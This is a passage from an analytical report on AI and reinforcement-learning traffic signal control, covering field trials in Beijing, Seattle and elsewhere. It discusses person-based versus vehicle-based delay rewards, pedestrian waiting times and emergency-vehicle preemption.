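Google's Green Light leaves control of the signals to engineers. Salford Media's *Greater Manchester trial will use Google AI to improve traffic flow* describes a trial in which Google studied traffic movements and recommended timing changes to reduce stop-and-go driving. Greater Manchester has 2,500 sets of signals, so even a small improvement in ordinary plans could affect far more junctions than VivaCity's 15. Many of those signals deliberately give priority to buses or pedestrians, so an engineer may have good reason to reject a change that would help only cars. Any measured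 gain would therefore reflect the engineers' choices as well as Google's software.

The largest American scheme also provides software for engineers. Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals* (2025) reports a claim by the supplier, Flow Labs, that the software will help engineers improve signal operations. We can't tell from the number of signals alone whether the software uses RL.

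Alibaba's City Brain, which began in Hangzhou in 2016, is a city data platform with several uses, including signal timing. A change in the city's average speed or congestion ranking could come from any of these uses, or from new roads and metro lines. RL researchers often simulate Hangzhou's streets, as Al Rafi and colleagues did, but those experiments do not test City Brain.

Beijing has two separate schemes. The first began as a pilot in Haidian district in 2025, expanded in 2026 and now controls 19 junctions. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that a large AI model analyses traffic volumes, queues and congestion and can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. At a congested junction, the system lengthens the green by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 junctions in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21 percent and a congestion index fell by about 19 percent.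 According to Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), the scheme was the city's first use of a large model for signal control.

The other scheme has covered 62 junctions in Chaoyang district since June. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes five software agents from the contractor, Qianfang Technology, that use navigation data and roadside video to coordinate, diagnose, optimize, control and evaluate. "Agent" here means a program with its own task, which need not learn from a reward. Neither this article nor the one on the 19 Haidian junctions mentions RL.

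Average delay at Chaoyang's main junctions fell by at least 15 percent, and stops on main roads fell by 25.2 percent after the system coordinated their green lights. The article also reports that stops on a round trip along Chaoyang Road, which passes 58 signals, fell from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8 outside peak hours, a drop of about 60 percent. This larger drop was on one road in light traffic, when it is easiest to give drivers consecutive green lights.

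The reports on both schemes leave out most of what readers need to judge the results, including who evaluated them and the dates of the periods compared. The Haidian report compares the new system with signals that keep the same timings all day, but does not say that the 13 junctions had worked that way before. In Chaoyang, police officers used to adjust signals by hand at busy times. The Beijing News' *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) welcomed the Chaoyang scheme but noted that its coverage was still limited. In October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still called Beijing's AI signal control a pilot.

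### RL in the field in 2025 and 2026

The largest documented use of RL on real roads in this period sets speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who report that this is the first field use of multi-agent RL for speed limit control, trained the agents in a traffic simulator before installing them on the highway. The agents set the limits at 67 points and made about 35 million decisions in the six months after their launch in March 2024.

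The system responded to unexpected congestion with 75 percent less delay and was 14 percent more accurate in warning drivers of slow traffic ahead. Preliminary data showed 26 percent fewer crashes for the amount of traffic, and half as many secondary crashes, which result from earlier ones. These results show that a highway agency can move an RL controller from a simulator to a busy road and keep it running, but not that RL improves junctions, where the controller must divide green time between road users whose paths cross.

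Research on signals has mostly stayed in simulation, even where a paper's title suggests otherwise. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, used traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida, to calibrate a simulated corridor. In simulation, their agents cut delay by 4.9 to 19.9 percent compared with actuated control. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated seven real junctions and used their existing signal timings as the baseline. The agents did better than this baseline for all movements at the measured traffic volumes, but the robustness tests covered only volumes from 10 percent below to 5 percent above those measured.

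In March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues still saw several obstacles to field use. Many studies simplify the signal's stages, few test trained agents thoroughly under changing demand, and training in a detailed simulator is slow.

The public evidence on RL agents that choose stages at real junctions therefore comes largely from VivaCity's trials. The company measured a 23 percent gain at one junction, but in Cambridge its system did not improve vehicle journey times over a well-tuned MOVA system. DALI adds some evidence that RL can safely adjust a few settings in a conventional optimizer. The paper does not compare DALI with a fixed-threshold version, so it is unclear whether RL contributed to the 40 percent reduction.

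### Comparing the percentages

| System and place | Does RL choose the timings? | Reported result | Baseline | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Junctions, one junction in Salford | Yes | 23% less time to get through the junction | Existing system | VivaCity |
| Smart Junctions, Cambridge | Yes | Similar vehicle journey times | Recalibrated MOVA8 | Outside evaluator |
| Surtrac, nine junctions in Pittsburgh | No | 26% less travel time, 40% less idling | Existing timings | Its developers |
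| DALI, three junctions in Richardson | No | 40% less delay | City's SCATS-like system | Its developers and city staff |
| Haidian, 13 junctions | Not stated | 21% higher speed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chaoyang, main junctions | Not stated | At least 15% less delay | Not stated | Not stated |

These percentages measure different things. DALI's 40 percent is a share of delay alone, while VivaCity's 23 percent is a share of the whole time it takes to get through the junction. DALI saved 11 seconds per vehicle at each junction, and VivaCity saved 12. If driving from one Richardson junction to the next took a minute without delay, DALI's saving would shorten the trip by only 13 percent. Haidian's 21 percent increase in speed would shorten a trip by 17 percent.

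A fall in traffic can also look like better control. For a queue with random arrivals and a steady rate of service, the average wait is proportional to

x / (1 − x)

Here x is demand as a share of capacity. The expression equals 9 at 90 percent of capacity and 5.7 at 85 percent, so about 6 percent less traffic cuts the wait caused by random arrivals by 37 percent, with no change to the signals. Total delay would fall by a smaller percentage, because the wait for a red light to end changes much less. Near capacity, a modest drop in demand could still produce a gain as large as Chaoyang's. That scheme's first three months included the school summer holidays, when traffic is often lighter.

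The best protection against this is to choose at random which of the two controllers runs each day and to compare the same hours at the same level of traffic. Of the signal trials in the table, VivaCity's test in Salford seems to have come closest to this design. Its results would be more convincing if the company had published them separately for each hour and traffic level.

None of the figures in the table includes pedestrians' waiting time. Torabi and colleagues go further than most by pricing the delay that DALI saved, at $31 an hour for each driver and nothing for passengers or pedestrians. Their formula gives $56,550 for the 260 hours, but the paper reports $65,550.

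## Pedestrians and bus passengers: counting vehicles or counting people

Vehicle delay adds up the time that vehicles lose, however many people are in them. Person delay adds up the time that people lose, whether they are driving, riding a bus or waiting at the kerb:

vehicle delay = Σ d

person delay = Σ n·d + Σ w

Here d is the delay of one vehicle, n is the number of people in it, and w is the time one pedestrian waits to cross. A cyclist counts as a vehicle with one person. The two totals would be equal if every vehicle carried one person and nobody walked. On a street with full buses and busy crossings, the totals can differ so much that minimising one favours a different road from minimising the other.

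### The same junction counted twice

In this example with invented numbers, all the lights are red and the controller must choose which road gets green first. On the main road, ten cars carrying 12 people need 20 seconds to clear. The side road has a bus carrying 40 people and three cars carrying four in total. Eight pedestrians want to cross the main road, which they can do while the side road has green. They need 25 seconds, so the side road's green must last that long. Changing from one stage to the other takes five seconds.

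If the main road goes first, everyone else waits 25 seconds. If the side road goes first, the main road waits 30 seconds.

| Who goes first | Vehicle delay (vehicle-seconds) | Person delay (person-seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 4 × 25 = 100 | 52 × 25 = 1,300 |
| Side road | 10 × 30 = 300 | 12 × 30 = 360 |

Switching the controller from counting vehicles to counting people makes it serve the side road first instead of the main road. Serving the side road first would still result in less person delay if the bus carried only three people.

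Without the bus, counting vehicles and counting people both favour the main road. The eight pedestrians and the four people in cars on the side road would lose 300 person-seconds by waiting, while the people on the main road would lose 360. Counting people helps bus passengers because one vehicle carries many of them, but it helps pedestrians only where enough of them are waiting.

### SCOOT on Mercer Street

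Seattle switched on SCOOT, which does not use RL, along Mercer Street around the start of April 2017. The street links the Interstate 5 freeway with Uptown and South Lake Union, two dense neighbourhoods where many people walk. Under the new system, walk signals were shorter and pedestrians had to press a button to get one.

The Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) gave its reasons in *Adapting to Mercer Street*, a set of answers to complaints. It said that a walk signal in every cycle, whether or not anyone was waiting, would slow all other traffic, including pedestrians on adjacent streets. The city had detectors for vehicles, buses and bicycles, but the system could detect waiting pedestrians only if they pressed a button. SDOT had shortened the walk signal to improve overall traffic flow, but anyone who pressed the button still got the minimum time needed to cross. It added that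 pedestrians had more opportunities to cross Mercer Street than before.

Mark Ostrow, an advocate for walking, gave a very different account in *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (2017). He wrote that the signals sometimes skipped the walk signal for two or more cycles and that people waited more than three minutes to cross. He also reported SDOT's own results for drivers. Eastbound trips along the corridor were 18 seconds faster in the morning and 2.7 minutes faster in the evening, while westbound trips were slower on average. SDOT's evaluation did not measure the effect on pedestrians. An evening saving of 2.7 minutes is large for a driver, so SCOOT may have reduced total person delay at that time, but nobody could calculate the total without data on pedestrians' waits.

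More frequent chances to cross do not necessarily mean shorter waits. Suppose a walk signal of g seconds appears once in every cycle of C seconds, and people arrive at random. Those who arrive during the walk signal do not wait. The others, a share (C − g)/C of the total, wait (C − g)/2 seconds on average. The average wait for everyone is therefore

W = (C − g)² / 2C

With a 120-second cycle, pedestrians wait an average of 27 seconds if the walk signal lasts 40 seconds, and 53 seconds if it lasts 7. To keep the average wait at 27 seconds with the 7-second walk signal, the cycle would have to fall to about 67 seconds, giving pedestrians 54 chances an hour to cross instead of 30. A push button can add to the wait if the controller will not start a walk signal late, because somebody who arrives alone just after the parallel traffic gets green must wait for the next cycle.

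About two months after the launch, SDOT lengthened the walk signal at six junctions for people walking along Mercer Street and crossing its side streets. According to SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer*, the walk signal rose from 7 to 15 seconds at Fairview, Westlake and Dexter avenues, and from 7 to 40 seconds at Terry, 6th and Taylor avenues. SDOT also adjusted two other junctions, which allowed it to cut the signal cycle throughout Uptown by 12 seconds.

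All six walk signals had lasted 7 seconds, the usual minimum in American practice. The Urbanist, a nonprofit news site in Seattle, explained that SCOOT had to give pedestrians a minimum time and gave them that "and no extra". As in the model crossing with a 120-second limit, giving pedestrians more than the minimum did not improve the measure the controller optimized.

The longer walk signals don't seem to have slowed drivers. SDOT chose their length based on how much green time the parallel traffic already got under SCOOT, and it found no harm to travel times on Mercer over the next two weeks. People crossing the side streets walk beside Mercer's traffic while it has a green light, so for much of that time the short walk signal had made them wait without helping anyone. Surtrac's later upgrade uses the same spare time. People crossing Mercer itself compete with its traffic, and these six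 changes did not help them.

Complaints continued in 2018, when the Seattle Pedestrian Advisory Board objected that the system counted a bus with 30 people as one car and ignored pedestrians. SCOOT did register a pedestrian's button press as a request, but its objective still consisted of vehicle delays and stops. Ostrow (2018) pointed out in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk* that the busiest bus routes cross Mercer Street, which made the problem worse for buses because they had to wait for the cars heading to and from the freeway. He wrote that SDOT staff had been willing the year before to include pedestrian delay in future evaluations, but that SDOT still did not measure it.

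According to The Urbanist, the city council intervened too, barring SDOT from going ahead with more adaptive systems until it presented a plan to better detect people walking, cycling and riding buses, and to account for them in the signal cycles.

### How long people wait before they cross on red

Both of Ostrow's articles describe people on Mercer Street giving up on waiting and crossing against the light. If long waits make this more common, a controller that doesn't account for pedestrians' waiting time may endanger them as well as delay them.

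*A Geographical and Temporal Risk Evaluation Method for Red-Light Violations by Pedestrians*, which concerns junctions in Suzhou, China, reviews earlier research and concludes that pedestrians become more likely to cross on red the longer they wait. In one study it cites, from India, the risk of a violation rose markedly towards the end of the red phase.

How long people will wait before crossing on red is harder to measure. A researcher watching a junction can see exactly how long someone waited if they cross on red. If someone crosses when the light turns green after 30 seconds, the researcher learns only that they were willing to wait at least that long. Leaving such people out would make pedestrians look less patient than they are. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, includes them as incomplete observations.

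Huan and Yang (2014), in *Waiting Endurance Time Estimation of Electric Two-Wheelers at Signalized Intersections*, applied this method to video of people riding electric bikes and scooters. About 13 percent of the riders would hardly wait at all, half would wait less than 49 seconds, and a quarter would still obey the signal after 100 seconds. Estimates for pedestrians are similar. *Modeling of Safe Braking Distance Considering Pedestrian Psychology and Vehicle Characteristics* cites research that puts the longest wait pedestrians will tolerate at about 40 to 50 seconds. It also proposes an S-shaped curve, in which the chance of reckless crossing rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The paper took the curve from a biological model of population growth because the shapes look alike, so its exact form is an assumption.

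These studies concern crossing on red, not injuries. Many people who cross on red do so when the road is clear, and the danger depends on the speed and volume of traffic as well as how long they have waited. The threshold of 40 to 50 seconds probably differs between cities, but it is far shorter than the 14 minutes that simulated pedestrians waited on average under one of the Manchester rewards.

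### Seattle's 2021 signal policy

In January 2021 SDOT adopted a policy for all of the city's roughly 1,100 signals. An advisory group with members from the city's pedestrian, bicycle, transit and freight boards helped draft it. The policy sets limits on the signal timings, whatever system calculates them, and does not add pedestrians to any optimizer's objective.

*SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing* (Emery, Chang and Rasmussen, 2021) sets a target and a maximum cycle length for each type of street. The last two columns of the table are calculations for a 7-second walk signal at the maximum cycle length, using the formula for W above and the 49-second limit that Huan and Yang found for half of riders.

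| Type of street | Target cycle (seconds) | Maximum cycle (seconds) | Average wait at maximum (seconds) | People who wait over 49 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 50–90 | 90 | 38 | 38% |
| Neighbourhood streets | 60–100 | 120 | 53 | 53% |
| Main streets and connectors between centres | 60–120 | 150 | 68 | 63% |
| Industrial access | 80–160 | 180 | 83 | 69% |

Only the downtown maximum keeps the average wait below 40 seconds. Waits are shorter under the target ranges and at the many crossings where the walk signal lasts longer than 7 seconds. Engineers may exceed the maximums for special events, construction and incidents, or where a junction's layout or a long crossing requires it.

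The second change lowers the walking speed that SDOT assumes when it calculates how long people need to cross, from 3.5 feet per second (1.07 metres) to 3.0 feet per second. Residents can ask for 2.5. Engineers must also check that somebody who starts at the push button, or six feet back from the kerb ramp, can reach the other side at 2.5 feet per second before the whole pedestrian interval ends.

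Crossing a 90-foot-wide road takes 25.7 seconds at the old walking speed, or 32.7 seconds including the 7-second walk signal beforehand. At the new speed, crossing takes 30 seconds and the total is 37. The check requires (90 + 6) / 2.5 = 38.4 seconds, so the engineer adds 1.4 seconds to the walk signal. This makes the pedestrian interval 5.7 seconds longer than under the old rule.

The third change is pedestrian recall, which shows the walk signal every cycle without a button press. It became the standard in the city's busiest districts, which contain about 65 percent of its signals. Exceptions include crossings with fewer than 25 pedestrians an hour and places where recall would delay buses by more than 20 seconds per cycle. Elsewhere, engineers consider recall if a crossing meets one of several thresholds. These include button presses in at least half of the cycles for most of the day,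 and more than 100 pedestrians an hour crossing the main street for at least four hours a day.

Under recall, the longest possible wait is less than one cycle, so limiting the cycle length also limits the wait. Without recall, the cycle length limits only the time between chances to cross, and a system that skips the walk signal, as Ostrow described on Mercer Street, can make people wait for several cycles.

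The three rules can also conflict with one another. A longer crossing time can force the engineer to lengthen the cycle, which makes everyone wait longer, including pedestrians. Emery and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the longer wait justified to give slower walkers enough time. They also expect that recall may add delay for all users in the busiest districts, and that shorter cycles may leave less time for coordinated greens on bus and freight routes. The city's 2017 argument against automatic walk signals still partly holds at quiet crossings, which explains the exceptions.

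The Seattle Department of Transportation's (SDOT) *We've updated our traffic signal policy* reports that nearly 480 junctions already had automatic walk signals and that the policy would raise the share to about two-thirds. SDOT expected no noticeable delays. One reason it gives for limiting cycle lengths is that people tend to cross without a walk signal after a long wait. The announcement also describes an earlier policy of giving pedestrians a few seconds' head start before cars get a green light. Where this had been in place for at least a year, the number of people hit by cars while crossing had fallen by nearly half, and serious injuries and deaths by a third. SDOT does not mention a comparison with similar junctions that had no head start, so other changes in traffic or safety could account for some of the fall.

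### The 2025 pilot on 15th Avenue NE

SDOT returned to adaptive control with a test at six signals on 15th Avenue NE, beside the University of Washington. The Federal Highway Administration published the results in *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025). The software, supplied by Q-Free, runs in the signal controllers, which exchange data over a fibre network. The report describes the software as adjusting timings to traffic volumes and does not mention RL.

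After several weeks of tuning, SDOT switched the adaptive software off for a week from noon on 31 March 2025, then on again for a week. It compared the 72 hours from Tuesday to Thursday in each week. With the software on, control delay, the delay that signals cause, fell from 15.5 to 13.7 seconds per vehicle. The average drive along the corridor was 9.2 seconds shorter northbound and 19.8 seconds shorter southbound.

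Bus times were much less consistent. The table gives average travel times in seconds over about 0.3 miles of the corridor.

| Time of day | Northbound, off | Northbound, on | Southbound, off | Southbound, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5am to 9am | 112.4 | 124.4 | 84.2 | 124.4 |
| 9am to 3pm | 136.2 | 113.8 | 97.4 | 112.1 |
| 3pm to 7pm | 166.5 | 132.0 | 124.1 | 106.0 |
| 7pm to 10pm | 121.0 | 133.1 | 118.8 | 103.9 |
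| 10pm to 5am | 122.1 | 107.7 | 114.6 | 105.8 |

Buses were faster in six of the ten comparisons and slower in four. In the morning, southbound buses took 40 seconds longer, an increase of 48 percent. SDOT thought other factors had probably affected bus times, such as how long buses stopped for passengers. That is plausible, because the travel times include stops and the test lasted only three days. But SDOT does not report time at stops separately from time at signals, so its figures cannot confirm the explanation. The morning result is also 124.4 seconds in both directions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

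Between 6am and 11am, the average southbound car saved 15.4 seconds. If a bus with 30 people on board lost 40.2 seconds, its passengers lost a total of 1,206 person-seconds, about as much as 78 people in cars gained. We can't tell whether the corridor's total person delay rose or fell that morning without knowing how many passengers were on each bus.

The published benefit-cost ratio covers only people in cars and trucks, so it cannot show whether the system is good for everyone on the street. SDOT put the benefit at $10,079 per weekday, with 64 percent from shorter travel times, 33 percent from more predictable ones and 3 percent from fuel. It multiplied this by 250 days a year and compared it with the cost of the system, which gave a ratio of 29 over five years and 37 over ten. The calculation assumes that a difference between two sets of three days will last for years, though drivers may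 change their routes and the timings may need further tuning. Even so, the ratio is high enough that the benefit to drivers could be much smaller and still exceed the cost.

SDOT had planned to test whether pedestrian delay stayed the same. It dropped the measure because all signals in the area were by then on pedestrian recall, so the test would not have been meaningful, according to FHWA's account. Recall guarantees a walk signal in every cycle, but the length of the cycle can still change. With a 7-second walk signal, lengthening the cycle from 90 to 110 seconds raises the average wait from 38 to 48 seconds. SDOT's monitoring software recorded cycle times, so engineers could have estimated the change in waits without counting pedestrians.

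A second experiment, at NE 43rd Street next to a light rail station, was meant to go further. Cameras counted pedestrians over five-minute periods. When the count was high, the software was supposed to run a stage for pedestrians in all directions more often over the next five minutes, just as it gives more green to a busy stream of cars. But when engineers connected the pedestrian counts, the traffic controller often fell back to flashing lights, apparently because it could not handle the counts along with its other systems. SDOT did not find the cause before the grant ended. The summary nevertheless says pedestrian recall led to more consistent crossings and fewer conflicts than dynamic detection. The evaluation does not support that comparison, because it lists pedestrian delay and conflicts as impossible to measure.

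Bicycle detection at the same junction worked better. Earlier versions had missed too many cyclists on wet nights. In the final test, which ran from first light to full daylight on a rainy morning, two cameras detected 97 percent of 175 cyclists, and the signal controller received every detection.

### RL rewards that count people

RL can use person delay directly if the simulator supplies the number of people in each vehicle. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* does this for three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. Its reward is

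r = −(people in delayed vehicles + pedestrians waiting)

A vehicle counts as delayed when it travels below 5 km/h, and everyone's delay has the same weight. The agents decide how to divide green time between the next two stages at each junction. One shared decision sets the total length of those two stages for the whole corridor.

The table compares this controller in simulation with CMRM, another RL method, and with fixed timings from a standard formula based on vehicle volumes. The figures are average delay per vehicle and average wait per pedestrian, in seconds.

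| Controller | Vehicles, off-peak | Pedestrians, off-peak | Vehicles, rush hour | Pedestrians, rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with person-based reward | 98 | 77 | 134 | 72 |
| CMRM | 156 | 46 | 238 | 57 |
| Fixed timings (no learning) | 166 | 317 | 311 | 304 |

The person-based controller had the lowest total delay for people in all seven scenarios, but pedestrians waited longer under it than under at least one rival in each of the six scenarios that included them. The paper suggests this is because people in vehicles greatly outnumbered pedestrians. The same thing happened at the invented junction once the bus was gone. A better optimizer can make pedestrians wait even longer. The paper's new way of dividing up the decisions cut total person delay by 16 to 47 percent in three scenarios but lengthened pedestrians' waits in all three.

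A city that aims to reduce person delay might accept this result, since more people save time than lose it, but a city worried about people crossing on red might prefer CMRM despite its much longer vehicle delays. For either city, RL's improvement over the fixed timings is weak evidence in its favor, because those timings left pedestrians waiting five minutes.

Other person-based rewards leave pedestrians out. In *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control*, Zhang, Nassir and Haghani (2026) simulated six junctions with cars, buses and trams. Their reward counts the people in stationary vehicles, partly at the agent's own junction and partly across the whole corridor. Buses and trams get no special weight, but stopping a full tram brings a larger penalty because it holds more people. Trams' waiting times fell fairly consistently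 across five traffic scenarios, while the results for buses varied more.

How much priority a bus receives depends on how many people each vehicle is assumed to carry. Zhang and colleagues drew these numbers at random, from 1 to 5 for cars and 15 to 50 for buses, so the average bus counts as much as about 11 average cars. If cars carried 1.5 people on average, the same bus would be equal to about 22 cars. The reward also treats a vehicle as delayed only below 0.02 km/h, so a full bus moving at walking pace adds nothing to the penalty. Under the 5 km/h threshold used in the Elgin Street study, most of that slow movement would count as delay.

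On a real street, a controller would need live estimates of how many people are in each car and bus and how many are on foot. Both Melbourne papers cite methods for estimating these numbers, but their experiments take them from the simulator. If the system assumed 10 passengers on a bus that carried 40, it would give them a quarter of the priority they were due.

Where there are many pedestrians, RL can serve them well without making drivers worse off, as Poudel and colleagues found on the campus road in Charlotte. However, much of that benefit came from replacing poor fixed timings. At the observed level of demand, pedestrians waited 2.1 seconds on average under RL, the same as when the researchers removed the signals from the seven crossings between junctions and had drivers give way. Vehicles waited 20.8 seconds under RL and 20.7 without those signals. The argument for keeping the signals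 is safety, since they separate pedestrians from vehicles. Without them, the simulation produced an average of 28 conflicts over who should go first when demand was two and a half times the observed level.

Pedestrian safety depends on giving people long enough to cross. The fixed timings in the experiment allowed 16 seconds for pedestrians at these crossings, 7 to step off the kerb and 9 to walk 32 feet. The RL agent chose a new setting every ten seconds, and the only addition the paper describes before a change to red is four seconds of yellow. A pedestrian stage chosen only once could therefore last at most 14 seconds. At the walking speed Seattle now assumes, the same crossing needs nearly 18 seconds. The agent also changed the signals more than five times as often as the fixed timings did, so some of the time it saved may have come from crossing times too short for slower walkers.

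The campus study and *DeCoR* also both give each crossing its own penalty and combine the penalties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Four crossings with a penalty of 5 each then count as 10, while one crossing with a penalty of 20 and three with none count as 20. A plain sum would be 20 in both cases. The agent therefore gains more by fixing one very bad crossing than by making small improvements at several tolerable ones.

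## Emergency vehicles: a term in the reward or an interruption from outside

A reward that counts people instead of vehicles favors a full bus, but it doesn't help an ambulance, which carries no more people than a family car. Suppose a junction serves 1,800 vehicles an hour and one ambulance waits there for 60 seconds. That wait adds about 0.03 seconds (60 / 1,800) to the hour's average delay, far less than the average varies by chance from one hour to the next.

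A controller that minimizes total delay can also keep an ambulance waiting when it reaches the signal. Suppose an immediate green would save the ambulance 40 seconds but stop 15 cars for 12 seconds each. If the controller minimizes vehicle delay, the ambulance waits, because the green would save 40 vehicle-seconds and add 180. If it minimizes person delay, with three people in the ambulance and one in each car, the green would save 120 person-seconds and add 180, so the ambulance still waits. Under vehicle delay, the ambulance gets the green only if the reward multiplies its delay by more than 4.5.

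Most cities would set that multiplier much higher. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) cites medical studies in which each minute of delay before defibrillation cuts the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 7 to 10 percent. But the multiplier only works if the controller can tell an ambulance from a van. A loop detector can't distinguish them, so the vehicle or its dispatcher has to send a separate message.

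### Preemption and priority

Traffic engineers usually handle emergency vehicles outside the optimizer, through preemption, which suspends normal signal operation. *Roadway Signal Preemption Functional Area*, a specification from the central Ohio planning body MORPC, requires preemption equipment to override whatever the signal is doing, stop conflicting traffic and give the approaching vehicle right of way.

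Priority adjusts normal operation without suspending it or skipping any stage. If a green is due to end in four seconds and a bus is eight seconds away, the controller might extend the green by five seconds and recover that time later in the cycle.

The NCUTCD (2013), a committee that proposes changes to the American signal manual, explained that a controller could at the time shorten or omit the pedestrian change interval when entering preemption, but not when giving priority. This interval gives people who have started to cross time to finish. The committee recommended keeping this exception for preemption only for trains and for boats at movable bridges.

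### One preemption, step by step

In this invented example, a fire engine approaches on the main road at 12 metres per second (43 km/h). The side road has green, and people are crossing the 60-foot-wide main road. Their seven-second walk signal began three seconds ago.

The fire engine's equipment sends a request that identifies its approach. The controller must then end the current stage safely. TxDOT's *Section 3*, written for signals near railway crossings, requires a programmed minimum green, walk time and pedestrian clearance before the stage can end. Here the walk signal has four seconds left, slower walkers need another 20 to finish crossing, and the intergreen takes five. The main road therefore gets green after 29 seconds, and the five cars queuing in each lane need ten more seconds to move off.

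The request must therefore come 39 seconds before the engine arrives, when it is about 470 metres away. Su, Deng and Sun put the range of optical detectors at 150 to 300 metres. An engine detected at 300 metres arrives in 25 seconds, before the light has changed. If the controller skipped the pedestrian clearance and went straight to the intergreen, the road would be clear of cars in time. But a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb as the walk signal began and walked at three feet per second would still be 36 feet from the far side when the main road got green.

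The controller then holds the green until the engine has passed. ITE's *Module 10B* (2022), a course for traffic engineers, calls this the dwell. An exit stage follows, often giving a green to the traffic that has waited longest, and then the signal returns to normal.

Recovering from a preemption can take longer than the preemption itself. Suppose a preemption leaves the junction 30 seconds out of step with its neighbours on a 90-second cycle, and the controller can correct ten seconds per cycle. Recovery then takes three cycles, or four and a half minutes. With six preemptions an hour, as might happen near a hospital, the junction would be out of step for 27 minutes of every hour.

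Su, Deng and Sun cite an earlier estimate that each poorly coordinated preemption adds 18 to 32 seconds of delay per vehicle in cross traffic. If 20 vehicles are affected, the total is 360 to 640 vehicle-seconds. A city that accepts this delay to save a fire engine 40 seconds values the engine's time at least 9 to 16 times as much as a car's.

### Emergency vehicles in the reward

The argument for using RL here is that preemption starts late and, as *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) points out, changes only the signals along the vehicle's route. A controller trained to prepare for an approaching ambulance could clear the streets ahead of it and manage the disruption afterwards.

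*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) adds an emergency term to a reward that also covers queues, waiting times and smooth changes of stage. A language model turns a dispatcher's written instruction into a list of the movements that need green. The term penalizes every mismatch between that list and the movements the chosen stage serves. Each stage serves four movements, so if the ambulance needs only one, the right stage still has a penalty of 3 for the three movements not requested. Any other stage has a penalty of 5. Choosing the right stage therefore improves the reward by only two points, multiplied by the term's weight.

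The table shows how much that weight matters at a simulated four-way junction. The figures are average waits in seconds.

| Reward | Emergency vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights | 23.5 | 77.5 |
| No emergency term | 72.4 | 75.1 |
| Equal weights | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Extra weight on emergencies | 18.2 | 79.2 |

Emergency vehicles waited as long with equal weights as they did with no emergency term in the reward. With the tuned weights, the term saved each emergency vehicle 49 seconds and delayed the average vehicle by about two seconds.

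A wait of 23.5 seconds is still long for an ambulance. The controller makes a decision only every 30 seconds, which may partly explain the wait. Emergency vehicles waited about 90 seconds under the fixed-time and actuated controllers, but neither had preemption, the method cities already use, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward term is better than preemption. If the language model fails, the list is empty and the ambulance counts as ordinary traffic. Payra and colleagues also simulated four real junctions in Kolkata, but with the emergency part switched off.

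Su, Deng and Sun let the dispatcher decide how much priority to give an emergency vehicle over other traffic. They train a neural network on recorded simulator runs, a method called offline RL, and give it a target score as one of its inputs. On a grid of 16 junctions, moving the target from one end of its range to the other cut the emergency vehicle's trip from 138.2 to 72.4 seconds and raised other vehicles' average delay from 5.4 to 16.8 seconds. With 100 other vehicles on the grid, each second saved would add about 17 seconds to their combined delay. A dispatcher could accept that delay for a cardiac arrest but not for a minor injury, without retraining the network. However, the simulator treats traffic as a flow through 75-metre cells, so it doesn't model how individual drivers react to a siren.

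### Learning the route and the signals together

An emergency vehicle's fastest route depends on the signals, and preemption changes the traffic on that route. *EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) therefore chooses the route and controls the signals together. Each junction stores an estimate of the travel time to the destination and keeps updating it from its neighbours' estimates and the current travel times to those neighbours. At each junction, the vehicle heads for the neighbour with the lowest total of the travel time to it and its estimated time to the destination.

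The signals have three rewards, depending on where the vehicle is:

- At the junction it is approaching, r = −1 for every five-second step until it has passed.
- At the next junction on its route, r = −0.5 × pressure − 0.5 × how full the street between the two junctions is.
- Everywhere else, r = −pressure.

The second reward favors emptying a street before the emergency vehicle enters it. When the researchers replaced it with a plain pressure reward in a simulation of Hangzhou, the emergency trip took 60 percent longer.

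In that simulation, the emergency vehicle took 195 seconds under the full system and 320 under the best rival, which combined a rule-based green wave with another RL controller and live rerouting. On 48 junctions in Manhattan, the times were 293 and 501 seconds. In both places, the average travel time for all vehicles was about 9 percent lower than under the best rival. But adding the green wave to fixed timings raised the average by 2 to 11 percent in Hangzhou, Manhattan and the networks without extra room for cars to pull over.

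Much of the gain depends on how the simulation models drivers pulling over. An emergency vehicle travels at full speed if the number of other vehicles on the street is at most

k + C − k / l

Here k is the street's normal capacity, C is the extra room on shoulders and in parking lanes, and l is the number of lanes. A two-lane street with room for 40 vehicles and eight more at the side has a limit of 28. The ambulance drives at full speed with up to 28 vehicles on the street, but a 29th slows it to the speed of the other traffic. Real drivers don't clear a lane so neatly. On an artificial grid with no extra room, the system beat the best rival by 8 to 14 percent. When some of the streets had extra room, its lead was 22 to 26 percent.

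None of these three systems has a reported field trial. Su, Zhong and colleagues leave field tests to future work, along with the problem of two emergency vehicles meeting at one junction.

### Seattle's Green Wave

Some of the field evidence on preemption is almost 50 years old. FHWA calls the technology "worthy of a new look" in a brief whose sources include a 1977 accident study from St. Paul and a 1978 time study from Denver. Seattle has more recent figures, from the same project as its adaptive pilot near the university.

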